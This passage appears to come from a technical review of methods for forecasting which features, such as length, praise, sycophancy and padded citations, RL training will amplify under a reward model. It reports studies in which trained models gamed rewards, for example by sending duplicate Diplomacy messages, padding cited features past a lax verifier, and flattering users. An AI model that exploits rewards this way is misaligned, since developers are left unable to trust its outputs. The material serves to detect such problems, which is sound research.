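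Under two of the eight altered reward models, answers grew until many hit the length limit, and the researchers excluded both models under a rule they had fixed in advance. The other six left 24 formatting changes to predict. For 20 of these, the predicted sign was the same for every starting policy, and all 20 went in the predicted direction. The covariances also accounted for 82% of the size of the changes in headers, lists and length. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers fitted a scaling coefficient for each feature to the same runs. When they applied those coefficients to three reward models that were real improvements on the original, the share fell to 66%, though all seven consistent predictions of direction were correct.

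The coefficients also show why the direction of a shift is easier to forecast than its size. By the formula for the optimal policy, a feature should shift by its covariance times $1/\beta$, where $1/\beta$ was 200 in these runs. After 200 steps, the policies had moved between a fifth and a quarter of the predicted distance. Forecasting the size of a shift therefore requires at least one earlier run for calibration.

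The researchers repeated the experiment with GRPO on three of the starting policies. This time 22 of the 24 forecasts had a consistent sign, and all 22 were correct. Dividing the rewards by each group's standard deviation, as in step 4, raised the explained share from 86% to 90% early on but made no difference by training step 200.

Forecasts of quality stopped being accurate sooner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues treated the gap between the trained reward and the scores of two stronger reward models as one more feature. Over steps 20–30, the predicted ranking of the six altered reward models by this gap matched the actual ranking almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.94). By steps 160–200, the actual ranking had largely reversed (−0.77). The late increases in the gap were largest where the policy had moved furthest from its starting point, so the researchers recommend repeating the measurement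 at a later checkpoint. The three real improvements kept their predicted order throughout.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes a similar approach to misbehaviour. Just before reinforcement learning, it measures how common a behaviour is and how many within-group standard deviations its rewards lie above those of the alternatives. It puts both measurements into a replicator equation, the standard description of competing types in a population, in which a type's log-odds rise in proportion to its advantage. A rise of 1 in log-odds takes a behaviour from 50% to 73% of answers, but only from 2% to 5%. With the rate constant fitted on a single run, the predicted gains in each component of the reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. The initial measurements also indicated whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards. But a grader had to detect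 the misbehaviours, so someone had to know what to look for, as with headers and lists.

### Where the features come from

The simplest features are counts, such as the number of words, headers, question marks or occurrences of "I cannot". They take very little compute, and anyone can check them. Known faults of reward models are a guide to what to count first. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier attempts to remove them. It also found preferences for the style of particular models and for the order of answers. Of these, only length is easy to count. Phrase counts miss paraphrases and include irrelevant uses. For example, a count of "I cannot" misses refusals worded differently but includes "I cannot recommend this café enough".

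An AI judge can recognise flattery or refusal however the answer phrases it, but it labels only the features named in its instructions, and its random mistakes weaken the correlations. If a feature occurs in half of the answers and the judge mislabels 10% of them at random, a true correlation of 0.10 appears as 0.08. The loss is larger for rare features. If a feature occurs in 2% of answers and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, most of the positive labels are false and the same correlation appears as 0.05. Systematic mistakes are worse because they can create false correlations. If the same model gives the reward and labels the features, it may mistake a confident tone for accuracy in both roles, and the accuracy label will then correlate with reward even if accurate answers score no better.

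Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features do not require anyone to name a behaviour beforehand. One runs the answers through a language model, passes the model's internal activity through the autoencoder, and records how active each of the autoencoder's tens of thousands of features was. Bhalla and colleagues also use interpretability tools to find what preference data would teach a model. The method misses anything the autoencoder did not learn to represent, and a pattern that unfolds over a long conversation may not correspond to any single feature.

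Developers can also easily mislabel an SAE feature. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward answers from GRPO training. The high-reward answers were longer, so a feature that separates the two sets might track good reasoning, length, or whether the answer reached a complete solution. A wrong label does not change the forecast that the feature will become more active, but a developer who thinks the feature tracks good reasoning will see no reason to intervene.

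The fourth source is a language model that reads high- and low-scoring answers and proposes what distinguishes them. In one experiment from *RewardExplainer* (2026), a model generated explanations for 50 pairs of answers that a public reward model had scored. Testing and merging these explanations left six possible routes to reward hacking, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Such hypotheses are easy to read, but they depend on what the sample contains. A behaviour that occurs in 2% of answers would appear about twice in 50 pairs. Each hypothesis also remains a guess until a count or a judge has measured the behaviour on all the rollouts.

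*RewardExplainer* filters its hypotheses with counterfactual tests, which check how the score would change if the answer differed in the proposed respect. These tests suit repairing a reward model, but they can discard hypotheses that are useful for a forecast. Wang, Zhang and colleagues made a second set of forecasts from such tests. They deleted each formatting feature from an answer, kept every other character, and recorded the drop in score. Forecasts from these drops explained 50% of the changes, against 82% for the covariances. Almost all of the difference came from length, where the drops explained 7% of the changes and the covariances 84%. They attribute this to longer answers containing more headers, and so scoring higher when headers raised the score. Deleting the headers measures the effect of the headers themselves and misses other features that tend to occur with them.

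*PoEM* (2026) doesn't require a list. It combines policies from earlier training runs to approximate the policy that a new reward would produce, so a developer can examine its behaviour directly. The approximation is reliable only when the earlier policies cover the direction in which the new reward would change the policy, and no one has yet tested whether the method can predict unintended effects.

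### From tokens to answers

An SAE gives each feature a value at every token, but the reward applies to the whole answer, so perhaps 300 values per feature have to be reduced to one. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used four methods: whether the feature was active at all, its maximum, its mean and its sum. The mean dilutes a behaviour that occurs only once, such as one flattering sentence in a long answer. The other three tend to grow with length. A feature active on a random 1% of tokens will appear at least once in 63% of 100-token answers and in 95% of 300-token answers. If the reward favours length, thousands of unrelated features will therefore correlate with reward. It helps to compare each feature's correlation with that of word count, and to check whether the feature's correlation remains among answers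 of similar length.

Yan and colleagues found that combining sums with rank correlation gave the highest share of useful features, but they kept all the methods because each revealed different behaviours. Soubki and colleagues used the maximum.

Many features are near-duplicates. An autoencoder may have one feature for compliments at the start of an answer, another for the word "great" and a third for exclamation marks, and all three will rise and fall together. The top 20 entries in a ranking may then describe only two or three behaviours. One remedy is to correlate the features, again after subtracting group averages, and merge those that are very highly correlated. Yan and colleagues instead had a language model describe each feature and group those with similar descriptions and contexts.

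Merging can also reveal behaviours that are too faint to detect in any single feature. Suppose four features each correlate at 0.06 with reward and at 0.3 with one another. After scaling them equally, their average correlates with reward at

$$0.06 \times \sqrt{\frac{4}{1 + 3 \times 0.3}} \approx 0.087.$$

The groups should not depend on the rewards, because otherwise one could get a strong correlation just by picking features that happened to match the rewards in this sample.

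The effect of a feature that matters only for some prompts can disappear in the overall average. Suppose that 400 of 500 prompts are harmless and 100 are dangerous, that refusals vary equally in both sets, and that refusing correlates with reward at −0.1 on the harmless prompts and +0.4 on the dangerous ones. The overall correlation is zero, although training would make refusals rarer on harmless prompts and more common on dangerous ones. Computing correlations separately for each type of prompt can reveal such effects, but smaller sets give noisier estimates. It is best to choose in advance a few types where a change in behaviour would matter, such as medical questions or requests for feedback.

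### How large does a correlation have to be?

With 500 prompts and groups of 8 there are 4,000 rollouts. Subtracting the averages uses up one degree of freedom in each group, which leaves 500 × 7 = 3,500. If a feature is unrelated to reward, its measured correlation will therefore have a standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(G-1)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3500}} \approx 0.017.$$

For a single feature chosen in advance, a correlation beyond 1.96 standard errors, or 0.033, would be significant at the usual 5% level. If we test 10,000 unrelated features by that standard, about 500 will pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests to keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%. Each feature must then be significant at the 0.000005 level, which requires a correlation of about 0.08, or 4.56 standard errors.

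The threshold rises slowly as the list grows: a feature needs a correlation of 0.047 to clear it in a list of ten and 0.085 in a list of 100,000. The number of prompts matters more. With 500 prompts, a feature with a true correlation of 0.05 would clear the threshold for 10,000 features only about one time in twenty. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 1,700 prompts. Prompts whose answers all receive the same reward reduce the effective sample. If a verifier passes every answer or fails every answer for 300 of the 500 prompts, the threshold rises to 0.12 because only 200 prompts remain.

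How much a correlation of 0.08 matters depends on how long training runs. By the first-order formula, a tilt of $t = 1$, measured in standard deviations of reward, would raise the frequency of a feature that occurs in half of the answers by 0.08 × 0.5, or four percentage points. A developer might ignore that increase in bulleted lists but not in false claims about having run a test.

The calculation relies on a normal approximation that fails for rare features. Suppose exactly one answer in each group of eight passes the verifier, and a feature occurs in just four answers, each in a different group. If all four pass, the correlation is 0.09. The probability of this is $(1/8)^4$, or 1 in 4,096. Among 10,000 such features, we should expect two or three to pass the corrected threshold by luck, although the correction was meant to make even one unlikely. Soubki and colleagues avoided the problem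 by keeping only features that were active in at least 10% of samples, but a filter like this also removes rare behaviours that might matter.

A permutation test deals with the problem more directly. Each round shuffles the rewards among the answers within each group, recomputes all 10,000 correlations, and records the largest absolute value. After a thousand rounds, the threshold is the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. This threshold accounts for rare features and uneven groups, and it is less strict than Bonferroni when many features are near-duplicates.

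A split-half check guards against a different error, taking the size of a correlation at face value when it was selected for being large. The check divides the prompts at random into two halves, ranks the features on the first, and measures the top-ranked features again on the second. With 250 prompts in each half, the standard error is 0.024, and the largest correlation among 10,000 unrelated features in the first half will be close to 0.1. In the second half, that feature's correlation will average zero. A real correlation will usually shrink somewhat but keep its sign. All answers to a prompt should go in the same half, because otherwise a peculiarity of that prompt will seem to replicate. Soubki and colleagues used a check of this kind to choose their 15 features from 32,768, ranking on one part of the data and confirming on another.

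Comparing the two halves also shows how reliable the ranking is as a whole. If the true correlations have a standard deviation of 0.03 across features, the two lists of estimates will correlate at about 0.6. At that level, the extremes of the list are informative, but the order in the middle is mostly noise.

### Reward and text features in simulated advice

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used text counts to find out what a reward had favoured. They used GRPO to train 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three settings: a therapy chatbot, a general chatbot advising on risky actions, and political questions. The reward came from a language model that predicted how satisfied a simulated user would be. Half of the users wanted encouragement or agreement, such as someone looking for a reason to start smoking.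 The analysis covers 15,636 answers to these users.

A second language model rated how far each answer encouraged the harmful action or echoed the user's politics. This avoided the circularity of having one model both reward and label the answers. The three researchers also rated 150 answers, and the model's ratings matched theirs about as closely as theirs matched one another's. They then looked for answers whose reward did not match the harm score. To account for the difference, they designed nine text features, including cautious phrases, refusals, referrals to professionals, questions and length. They then fitted a linear regression of reward on the harm score and the text features. The table gives the share of the variation in reward that each fit explains.

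| Setting | Answers | Harm score alone | With text features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on actions | 5,080 | 29% | 48% |
| Therapy | 5,528 | 5% | 24% |
| Politics | 5,028 | 65% | 70% |

Cautious phrases and refusals lowered the reward in all three settings, and in therapy caution had a larger coefficient than harm. Asking the user questions raised the reward in the two advice settings, so a model could gain reward there by pleasing the user without encouraging anything dangerous. The researchers had expected words such as "however" to lower the reward in politics, because these users wanted agreement, but such words raised it. Many answers mentioned the opposing view first and then explained why the user was right. Without reading examples, the researchers might have concluded that the reward favoured balance.

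Eshuijs and colleagues point out that the models may have produced few harmful answers in the therapy setting, which would leave the regression with little variation to work with. The low figure for therapy therefore does not show that harmfulness had no effect on the reward.

The analysis has two weaknesses as a forecast of training. First, it pools answers from different models and prompts, so some of the coefficients may reflect differences between prompts, which training cannot change. Second, a regression coefficient measures a feature's association with reward when the other features are held fixed, but training does not hold them fixed. In the café example, the rewards equal exactly 0.1 + 0.6 for a warning + 0.8 for praise, so word count gets a coefficient of zero if we add it to the regression. Yet word count correlates with reward at 0.99, and training would make the answers longer.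 The ranking should therefore use the plain correlations, and regression can then help to explain them.

### SAE features in a game of Diplomacy

Yan and colleagues worked with a much longer list, the roughly 262,000 features of a publicly available autoencoder for Google's Gemma 3. They trained a different model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate and betray one another. Two GRPO runs, each with 25 batches of 8 groups of 16 games, produced 6,400 games. The main analysis used 900 games from the run in which the model improved. The researchers fed the transcripts to Gemma, so they did not need access to Qwen's internal activity. However, the features reflect how Gemma represents the text and may miss distinctions that only Qwen makes.

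Their main analysis correlated each feature with the training step, so it shows changes that had already happened and cannot forecast them. To test the resulting hypotheses, they showed language models one passage from early in training and one from late, and asked which came later, with and without the hypothesis as a hint. The hint significantly improved the answers for 26 of 29 groups of SAE features, 9 of 20 single features and 3 of 14 hypotheses that a language model had proposed from summaries of the games. In a variant, they correlated features with each game's reward instead of the training step, and the share of useful hypotheses was about the same.

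The test somewhat favours SAE features because the passages were only 250 tokens long, which is enough to recognise a player posing as Napoleon but rarely enough to see a plan to betray an ally several turns later. Three developers of the Diplomacy environment had rated the language model's hypotheses the most helpful of the three kinds. When 32 volunteers tried the same task, some hypotheses that had seemed sensible made them less accurate, so people's impression that a feature is meaningful is a poor substitute for a measurement.

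Another problem with the correlations with reward is that the method, as described, does not subtract group averages. Rewards rose over the run, and so did the use of royal titles and imperial rhetoric, so the two would correlate across the whole run even if players who used this language did no better than others in games from the same starting position. To make a forecast, one would use only games from the untrained model and compare them within groups.

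Even this might not have predicted that the model in the same run would begin to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. The reward included 0.02 points for each message during certain phases of the game, and the model learned to send duplicate messages. A within-group correlation could have revealed the link between the two habits if games with repeated messages already contained repeated diary entries at the start. But if the habit spread only because similar actions share parameters, the initial games would have contained no sign of it.

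No published study appears to have carried out all seven steps before a GRPO run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested within-prompt forecasts of a few features they had chosen themselves. Soubki and colleagues ranked tens of thousands of features but followed only 15, and did not try to establish what those 15 meant. Researchers have tested the parts of the procedure separately, but it is still unknown how many of the behaviours that a run will change would be found by applying the full procedure to a long list.

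## How are unintended features told apart from those the reward was meant to track?

A ranking by correlation shows which features training will probably make more or less common, but not which of those changes the designer intended. Judging that requires a list of the features the reward was meant to track, which the designer should write before looking at the ranking. People who already know that the high-scoring answers are long and complimentary can easily persuade themselves that they wanted thoroughness and warmth all along.

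Each entry in the list of intended behaviours needs a measurable feature, the direction in which it should move, and the prompts to which it applies. An AI judge can label whether an answer warns about a serious risk, for example, but "helpfulness" is too vague to compare with a correlation. The list can also include limits, such as a maximum 10% increase in average answer length.

Suppose the designer of the café adviser wanted answers to warn about serious risks and admit gaps in the model's knowledge. Comparing these two aims with the ranking might give the following result (the figures are invented).

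| Feature | On the list? | Correlation with reward | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about serious risks | yes | +0.30 | intended |
| Quotes figures from the user's plan | no | +0.15 | harmless companion |
| Praises the plan | no | +0.22 | off-target |
| Admits gaps in its knowledge | yes | −0.01 | intended but unrewarded |

A harmless companion is an unintended feature that tends to occur with an intended one and does no damage. Here, answers that warn about a risk often quote the user's figures to explain it. Praise is off-target because it correlates with reward and the designer would not want it to spread. The unrewarded feature is the easiest to overlook because its correlation with reward is near zero. It ranks in the middle, among thousands of irrelevant features, so one has to look it up by name.

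No statistic can determine whether a feature that accompanies the intended one is harmless, because that depends on its consequences and on how common it becomes. A disclaimer may be fine in one answer out of ten, but users may learn to skip it if it appears in every answer.

### Holding the intended feature fixed

Suppose a reward was meant to track accuracy. Accuracy correlates with reward at 0.8, the use of technical terms correlates with reward at 0.5, and the two features correlate with each other at 0.6. Do technical terms raise the score, or do they merely occur in accurate answers? The partial correlation removes from both the reward and the technical terms whatever a linear relationship with accuracy predicts, and correlates what is left. With $f$ for technical terms, $g$ for accuracy and $r$ for reward,

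$$\rho_{fr\cdot g} = \frac{\rho_{fr} - \rho_{fg}\,\rho_{gr}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{fg}^2)(1-\rho_{gr}^2)}} = \frac{0.5 - 0.6 \times 0.8}{\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.36}} = \frac{0.02}{0.48} \approx 0.04.$$

If technical terms were linked to reward only through accuracy, their correlation with reward would be 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The observed correlation is 0.5, so the reward hardly responds to technical terms apart from their link to accuracy.

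The first-order prediction is still that technical terms will become more common, because it depends on their plain correlation with reward, which is 0.5. A tilt of $t = 0.2$, measured in standard deviations of reward, raises the feature by about a tenth of its own standard deviation.

Once nearly every answer is accurate, accuracy barely varies, so the remaining correlation between technical terms and reward is roughly the partial correlation, which is near zero. The use of technical terms should therefore level off, though nothing would reduce it. Removing their direct effect on the reward would achieve almost nothing, because that effect is already small. A designer who wants fewer technical terms would have to penalise them or weaken their link with accuracy.

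The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose flattery has no correlation with reward, but it correlates with accuracy at −0.5, and accuracy correlates with reward at 0.6. The partial correlation of flattery with reward, controlling for accuracy, is then 0.3/0.69, or about 0.43. Among equally accurate answers, the more flattering ones tend to get higher reward, but the raw correlation doesn't show this because flattering answers also tend to be less accurate. The first-order forecast is that flattery will not change, and at first it doesn't. As accuracy stops varying, flattery starts to rise, midway through a run that looked safe at the beginning.

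As before, both calculations require subtracting group averages first. With several intended features, one regresses the reward and the feature being tested on all of them and correlates the residuals. The result also depends on how well the intended features are measured. If the accuracy labels correlate at only 0.9 with true accuracy, and their errors are random, the partial correlation for technical terms is 0.19 instead of 0.04. A judge's mistakes about accuracy can therefore make the reward appear to favour a feature in its own right when that feature only tends to accompany accuracy.

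### Editing an answer and scoring it again

A partial correlation can control only for features that someone has measured. A more direct test is to change only one feature of an answer and score the answer again. Deleting the praise from café answer A lowers its score from 1.5 to 0.7. Answer D stays at 0.1 when we add sixty words of neutral background, so the reward responds to praise and not to length.

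Edits can easily change more than intended. Deleting a compliment also shortens the answer and may leave an awkward transition, so one should also delete an equally long sentence without a compliment and compare the results. Adding compliments to answers that lack them is another useful test. Even a clean edit may produce text that the policy would never write, and a reward model's score for such text may be a poor guide to how it scores the answers that training will compare.

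Edits help explain the ranking but cannot replace it, because editing a feature leaves out the other features that tend to occur with it, as in the formatting experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues.

In 2024, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* already combined a search for features with edits to them. It examined a reward model with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's public preference data. The study trained sparse autoencoders on six of the model's layers, with about 32,000 features each, and analysed the 2,000 pairs of answers with the largest score differences. It used a fast linear approximation to pick out the 300 features that seemed to matter most in a layer, then switched them off one at a time and measured how the score changed.

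Many of the features looked superficial. Switching off a feature for "I don't know" raised one answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Web addresses lowered the score, and a correct answer about the capital of France scored higher if it was followed by an exchange of thanks or an admission that the user had been right. Switching off the features responsible usually removed only part of the effect. A reader counted web addresses in the training data and found 940 pairs where only the rejected answer contained one, compared with 199 where only the preferred answer did, so the model had probably learned the bias against them from its data.

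Another reader asked whether the autoencoder was necessary, since one could read high-scoring answers, guess what they had in common, and test the guess by editing the answers. The study did not compare the two methods. Its author replied that features help to isolate an effect, but thought the existing setup was unlikely to find spurious features automatically. The reward model was also weak even for its time, so its crude preferences are a poor guide to those of current reward models.

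### Biases in five reward models

Calling a preference a bias requires knowing which answer deserves the higher score. Fein and colleagues therefore used questions with known answers and varied other features while keeping correctness fixed. They tested four reward models close to the state of the art and, for contrast, a fifth based on DeBERTa, an older network.

The test for length used school mathematics problems with three answers each: a correct one averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184, and a wordier version of the correct one averaging 477. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short but usually chose it when it was long. Several newer models had the opposite bias and lost accuracy when the correct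 answer was long, which a designer who tested only for a preference for long answers would have missed. The developers of these newer models had selected training data to remove that preference and had apparently overcorrected.

The other tests also found biases in every model. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Moving the correct option within a list changed accuracy by 2% to 28%. To measure preferences for the style of particular language models, the researchers calculated how much more probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model than under the others. The correlation between this relative probability and reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but was 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model.

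One test for sycophancy used only questions that a reward model had answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. The test then added a suggestion and measured how often the model's preferred answer matched it.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
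| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Agreement should be 0% in the first column, where the user is wrong, and 100% in the second, where the user is right. A single entry for "agrees with the user" in the list of intentions can't separate these cases. The list needs one entry for agreeing with users who are right and another for agreeing with users who are wrong, and the correlations have to be computed separately for the two kinds of prompt.

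Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases without retraining the reward models. A reward model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers $h$, its internal activity just before the final score. The researchers averaged $h$ over answers with the unwanted feature and over matching answers without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a direction $p$. They then replaced $h$ with

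$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p,$$

where $\alpha = 1$ removes everything along that direction. If the score is a weighted sum $w^\top h + b$, as in most reward models, the correction changes it by $-\alpha\,(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$. The change is large for answers in which the feature is strong, provided that the score depended on that direction to begin with.

The correction worked fairly well for length, hedging and position. One test is particularly relevant to forecasting because it measured the correlation between length and reward among 64 answers to the same prompt. On 512 general prompts, the average absolute correlation across the five models fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On mathematics problems it fell from 0.076 to 0.007, while the share of correct answers among those the reward models ranked first rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, was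 70.1% before the corrections and 69.3% with all of them applied. The researchers accepted a loss of up to five points, a generous margin given that the top five reward models on the leaderboard differ by only about that much.

Removing a direction can also remove useful information. In a separate experiment, the researchers labelled answers as having low, medium or high confidence and checked whether the reward models preferred higher confidence for correct answers. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Confidence was mostly an off-target feature for the first model and partly an intended one for the second.

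The correction failed for sycophancy, because the researchers could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other losses. They also did not train any policies on the corrected rewards, so their results show what the reward models respond to but not how much of it a policy would learn.

### An index of distortion

With a list of intentions, one can go beyond yes-or-no entries and give each a weight. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, treat a model as an employee who divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, some of which affect the reward and some of which do not. Let $w_i$ be the importance of aspect $i$ to the designer, $r_i$ its weight in the reward, and $\lambda$ the degree to which the model's behaviour follows the reward rather than the designer's actual aims. The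 distortion index is

$$D_i = \lambda\,\frac{r_i}{w_i} + (1 - \lambda),$$

where $r_i = 0$ for an aspect that the reward does not cover. Such aspects always have the lowest index, and Wang and Huang prove that, in their model, they receive no more effort than the designer would want, and usually less. They suggest obtaining $r_i$ from the reward model by differentiation and $w_i$ from experts or user studies, so that a developer could calculate the ranking before deployment.

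Wang and Huang also state that aspects with an index above 1 receive too much effort. This is not true in general, because effort is limited and an aspect's share depends on its index relative to the others. Suppose three equally important aspects have indices of 3, 1.1 and 0.5, and quality rises with the square root of effort. The second aspect then gets about 12% of the effort, although a third would be ideal. Multiplying the reward by ten would also change the index but not GRPO's advantages.

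A software library offers something under the same name. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a set of tools for examining reward models whose weights are public. Its distortion index measures how well a set of test pairs covers each aspect of quality. Each test pair gets a score $c$ between 0 and 1 for how strongly the reward model separates the two answers, relative to the other pairs. The coverage of aspect $d$ and its index are

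$$C(d) = 1 - \prod_i (1 - c_{id}), \qquad D(d) = 1 - \frac{C(d)}{\max_{d'} C(d')},$$

where the product runs over the test pairs for that aspect.

The index therefore depends on the tester as well as the reward model. If honesty has one test pair with a score of 0.5 and the best-covered aspect has full coverage, the index for honesty is 0.5. Adding a second pair with the same score lowers it to 0.25, though the reward model has not changed. With no pairs for honesty, the index is 1 by construction, even if the reward model strongly favours honest answers. The index also ignores the designer's weights, which were central to Wang and Huang's version.

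Nobody appears to have tested whether this index predicts reward hacking. The package page for *reward-lens* describes the index as predicting which aspects are likely to be hacked but reports no test of that claim. Nadaf proposes testing it by training a reward model with one aspect deliberately missing, computing the index, training a policy on the reward model, and checking whether the missing aspect is the one that gets worse.

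The library's other tools need similar caution. The library includes pairs of answers that differ in length, confidence, formatting, sycophancy or repetition, but only one to three pairs for each. Two well-known reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, showed opposite preferences about confidence, but this result is based on only two pairs. Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs per feature for a reliable result.

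The internal components that seem to contribute most to a reward model's score may not be the ones that affect it most when changed. Nadaf split the score into contributions from 64 components, then measured how the score changed after replacing each component's activity with its activity from the rejected answer. The average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. The experiment used a single pair of answers for each of three aspects of quality, so the exact values mean little. But the result is a reason to confirm by intervention any claim that a reward model responds to some internal feature, instead of relying on how much the feature seems to contribute.

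### Checking a verifier against an exact standard

The tests so far have each covered one suspected feature. If one could calculate the correct reward for any answer, one could measure how far a given reward departs from it overall. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task where this is possible. A set of rules allows or blocks requests by software agents based on ten features, such as the tool requested, the target and the user's role. The model must cite the features responsible for each decision. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can determine which features are relevant to any decision. The exact reward combines precision (the share of cited features that are relevant) with recall (the share of relevant features that are cited), and subtracts penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision.

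The researchers then weakened the verifier in ways that resemble common practice. An outcome-only verifier checks the decision and ignores the explanation. A sufficiency verifier checks whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, so an answer that cites everything passes. A recall-only verifier also does not penalize irrelevant citations. Other versions misread citations at random, confused related features, used outdated rules, or used a language model to extract the citations.

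Before training, the researchers wrote test answers with known faults for 60 cases, including answers padded with irrelevant features. They compared pairs of these answers and calculated the *selection error*, the probability that a verifier scores the worse answer higher, with ties counting as half. A verifier that chooses at random has a selection error of 0.5. They also recorded whether each verifier scored answers too high on average ("optimistic") or too low ("pessimistic").

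They then trained a four-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps, computing advantages within groups, and scored the results with the exact reward on rules the model had not seen. The starting score was 0.731. Where two values appear in the table, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier | Selection error before training | Exact score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
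| Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Recall-only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Misreads 30% of features | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Outcome-only | 0.504 | 0.714 |

Every verifier with a selection error below 0.05 improved the model, and every one above 0.13 left it below its starting score, although the drop for the outcome-only verifier was within the margin of error. That verifier had the highest selection error but harmed the model comparatively little, because it soon gave every answer the same score. In 137 of the 150 steps, scores did not differ within groups, so the model had nothing to learn from.

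Selection error alone does not show which behaviour will grow. The researchers predicted padding before training because the sufficiency verifier could not distinguish padded test answers from precise ones, though they did not register the prediction with a timestamp. During training against this verifier, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. Answers did not become longer overall, so a word-count check would have missed the padding.

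The language-model verifier shows why one should look at rankings as well as average scores. At the start of training, it gave the model's answers an average score of 0.884, compared with an exact score of 0.731, and the researchers informally expected the model to exploit this gap. But the verifier's selection error in the audit was only 0.090, and it scored the test answers slightly too low on average. The trained model reached 0.865, about as good as with the exact reward, because adding the same bonus to every answer leaves advantages unchanged.

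Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula to predict the damage a faulty verifier does, defined as the exact score of the model trained on the exact reward minus that of the model trained on the faulty verifier. The damage was approximately $\beta s u$, where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps in which the scores within groups differed. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. An optimistic verifier tends to reward a fault that the model can find and repeat, whereas a pessimistic one mostly fails to reward good answers.

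The researchers made the fit after the first set of runs, so it describes those runs but did not predict them. When they repeated the experiment with different software and a second model, the constants fell to 0.57 and 0.18. The sufficiency verifier again caused damage in all ten repetitions, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. However, it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and five attempts to explain the difference failed. The audit therefore predicts which verifiers are dangerous better than it predicts how much damage they cause.

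An overall quality score can also conceal the off-target behaviour. When the researchers tested the padding model on real access rules, it had the highest combined score of any version, 0.779. It cited nearly everything, so its recall was 0.965, which outweighed its poor precision on those rules. Most tasks have no exact reward, since a developer who had one would train on it. The method can still be used on a part of the task where the truth is known, such as the mathematics questions that Fein and colleagues used, but the reward may behave differently on the rest.

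### Can anyone list everything they intend?

Designers cannot write down everything they want from a model, and the most damaging surprises may involve things nobody thought to mention. The designer of the café adviser is unlikely to have written "does not thank itself" or "does not send the same message twice". In Wang and Huang's model, any aspect of quality missing from the reward suffers, and they assume that every realistic reward misses some.

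The comparison doesn't require a complete list. Designers can judge a specific prediction more easily than they can think of every unwanted behaviour a reward might strengthen. The ranking gives them such predictions, for example that the reward will probably make the model concede that the user is right even when the model was right. If 200 of 10,000 features are above the threshold for chance, and these merge into 40 groups, a designer can read examples from all of them in a day. The written list then mainly keeps hindsight from influencing the designer's judgement of the features on it. To avoid the same bias for unlisted features, the designer can decide, before learning the sign of each group's correlation, whether that group should become more common.

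No experiment seems to have compared designers who see a ranking with designers who have only the open question, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The reply also holds only if someone has read enough answers to label the groups correctly.

The ranking is much less useful for finding intended features that go unrewarded. A designer who never thought to list "admits gaps in its knowledge" will not notice it in 5,000th place with a correlation of −0.01. Finding such omissions requires asking more people what the reward should track, such as raters, prospective users, and the people who will handle complaints.

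## How well have predictions from preference data matched what models learned?

The within-group comparison carries over to preference data, because a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt form a group of two. Give the chosen response a reward of 1 and the rejected one a reward of 0. The mean and the standard deviation are then both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If $d_i$ is a feature's value in the chosen response of pair $i$ minus its value in the rejected one, the within-group correlation reduces to

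$$\rho_f = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\overline{d^2}}},$$

the average difference divided by the root of the average squared difference. Suppose that among 1,000 pairs, 60 have a compliment only in the chosen response and 40 only in the rejected one. The correlation is 0.02/0.32, or about 0.06, which is twice its standard error of 0.03.

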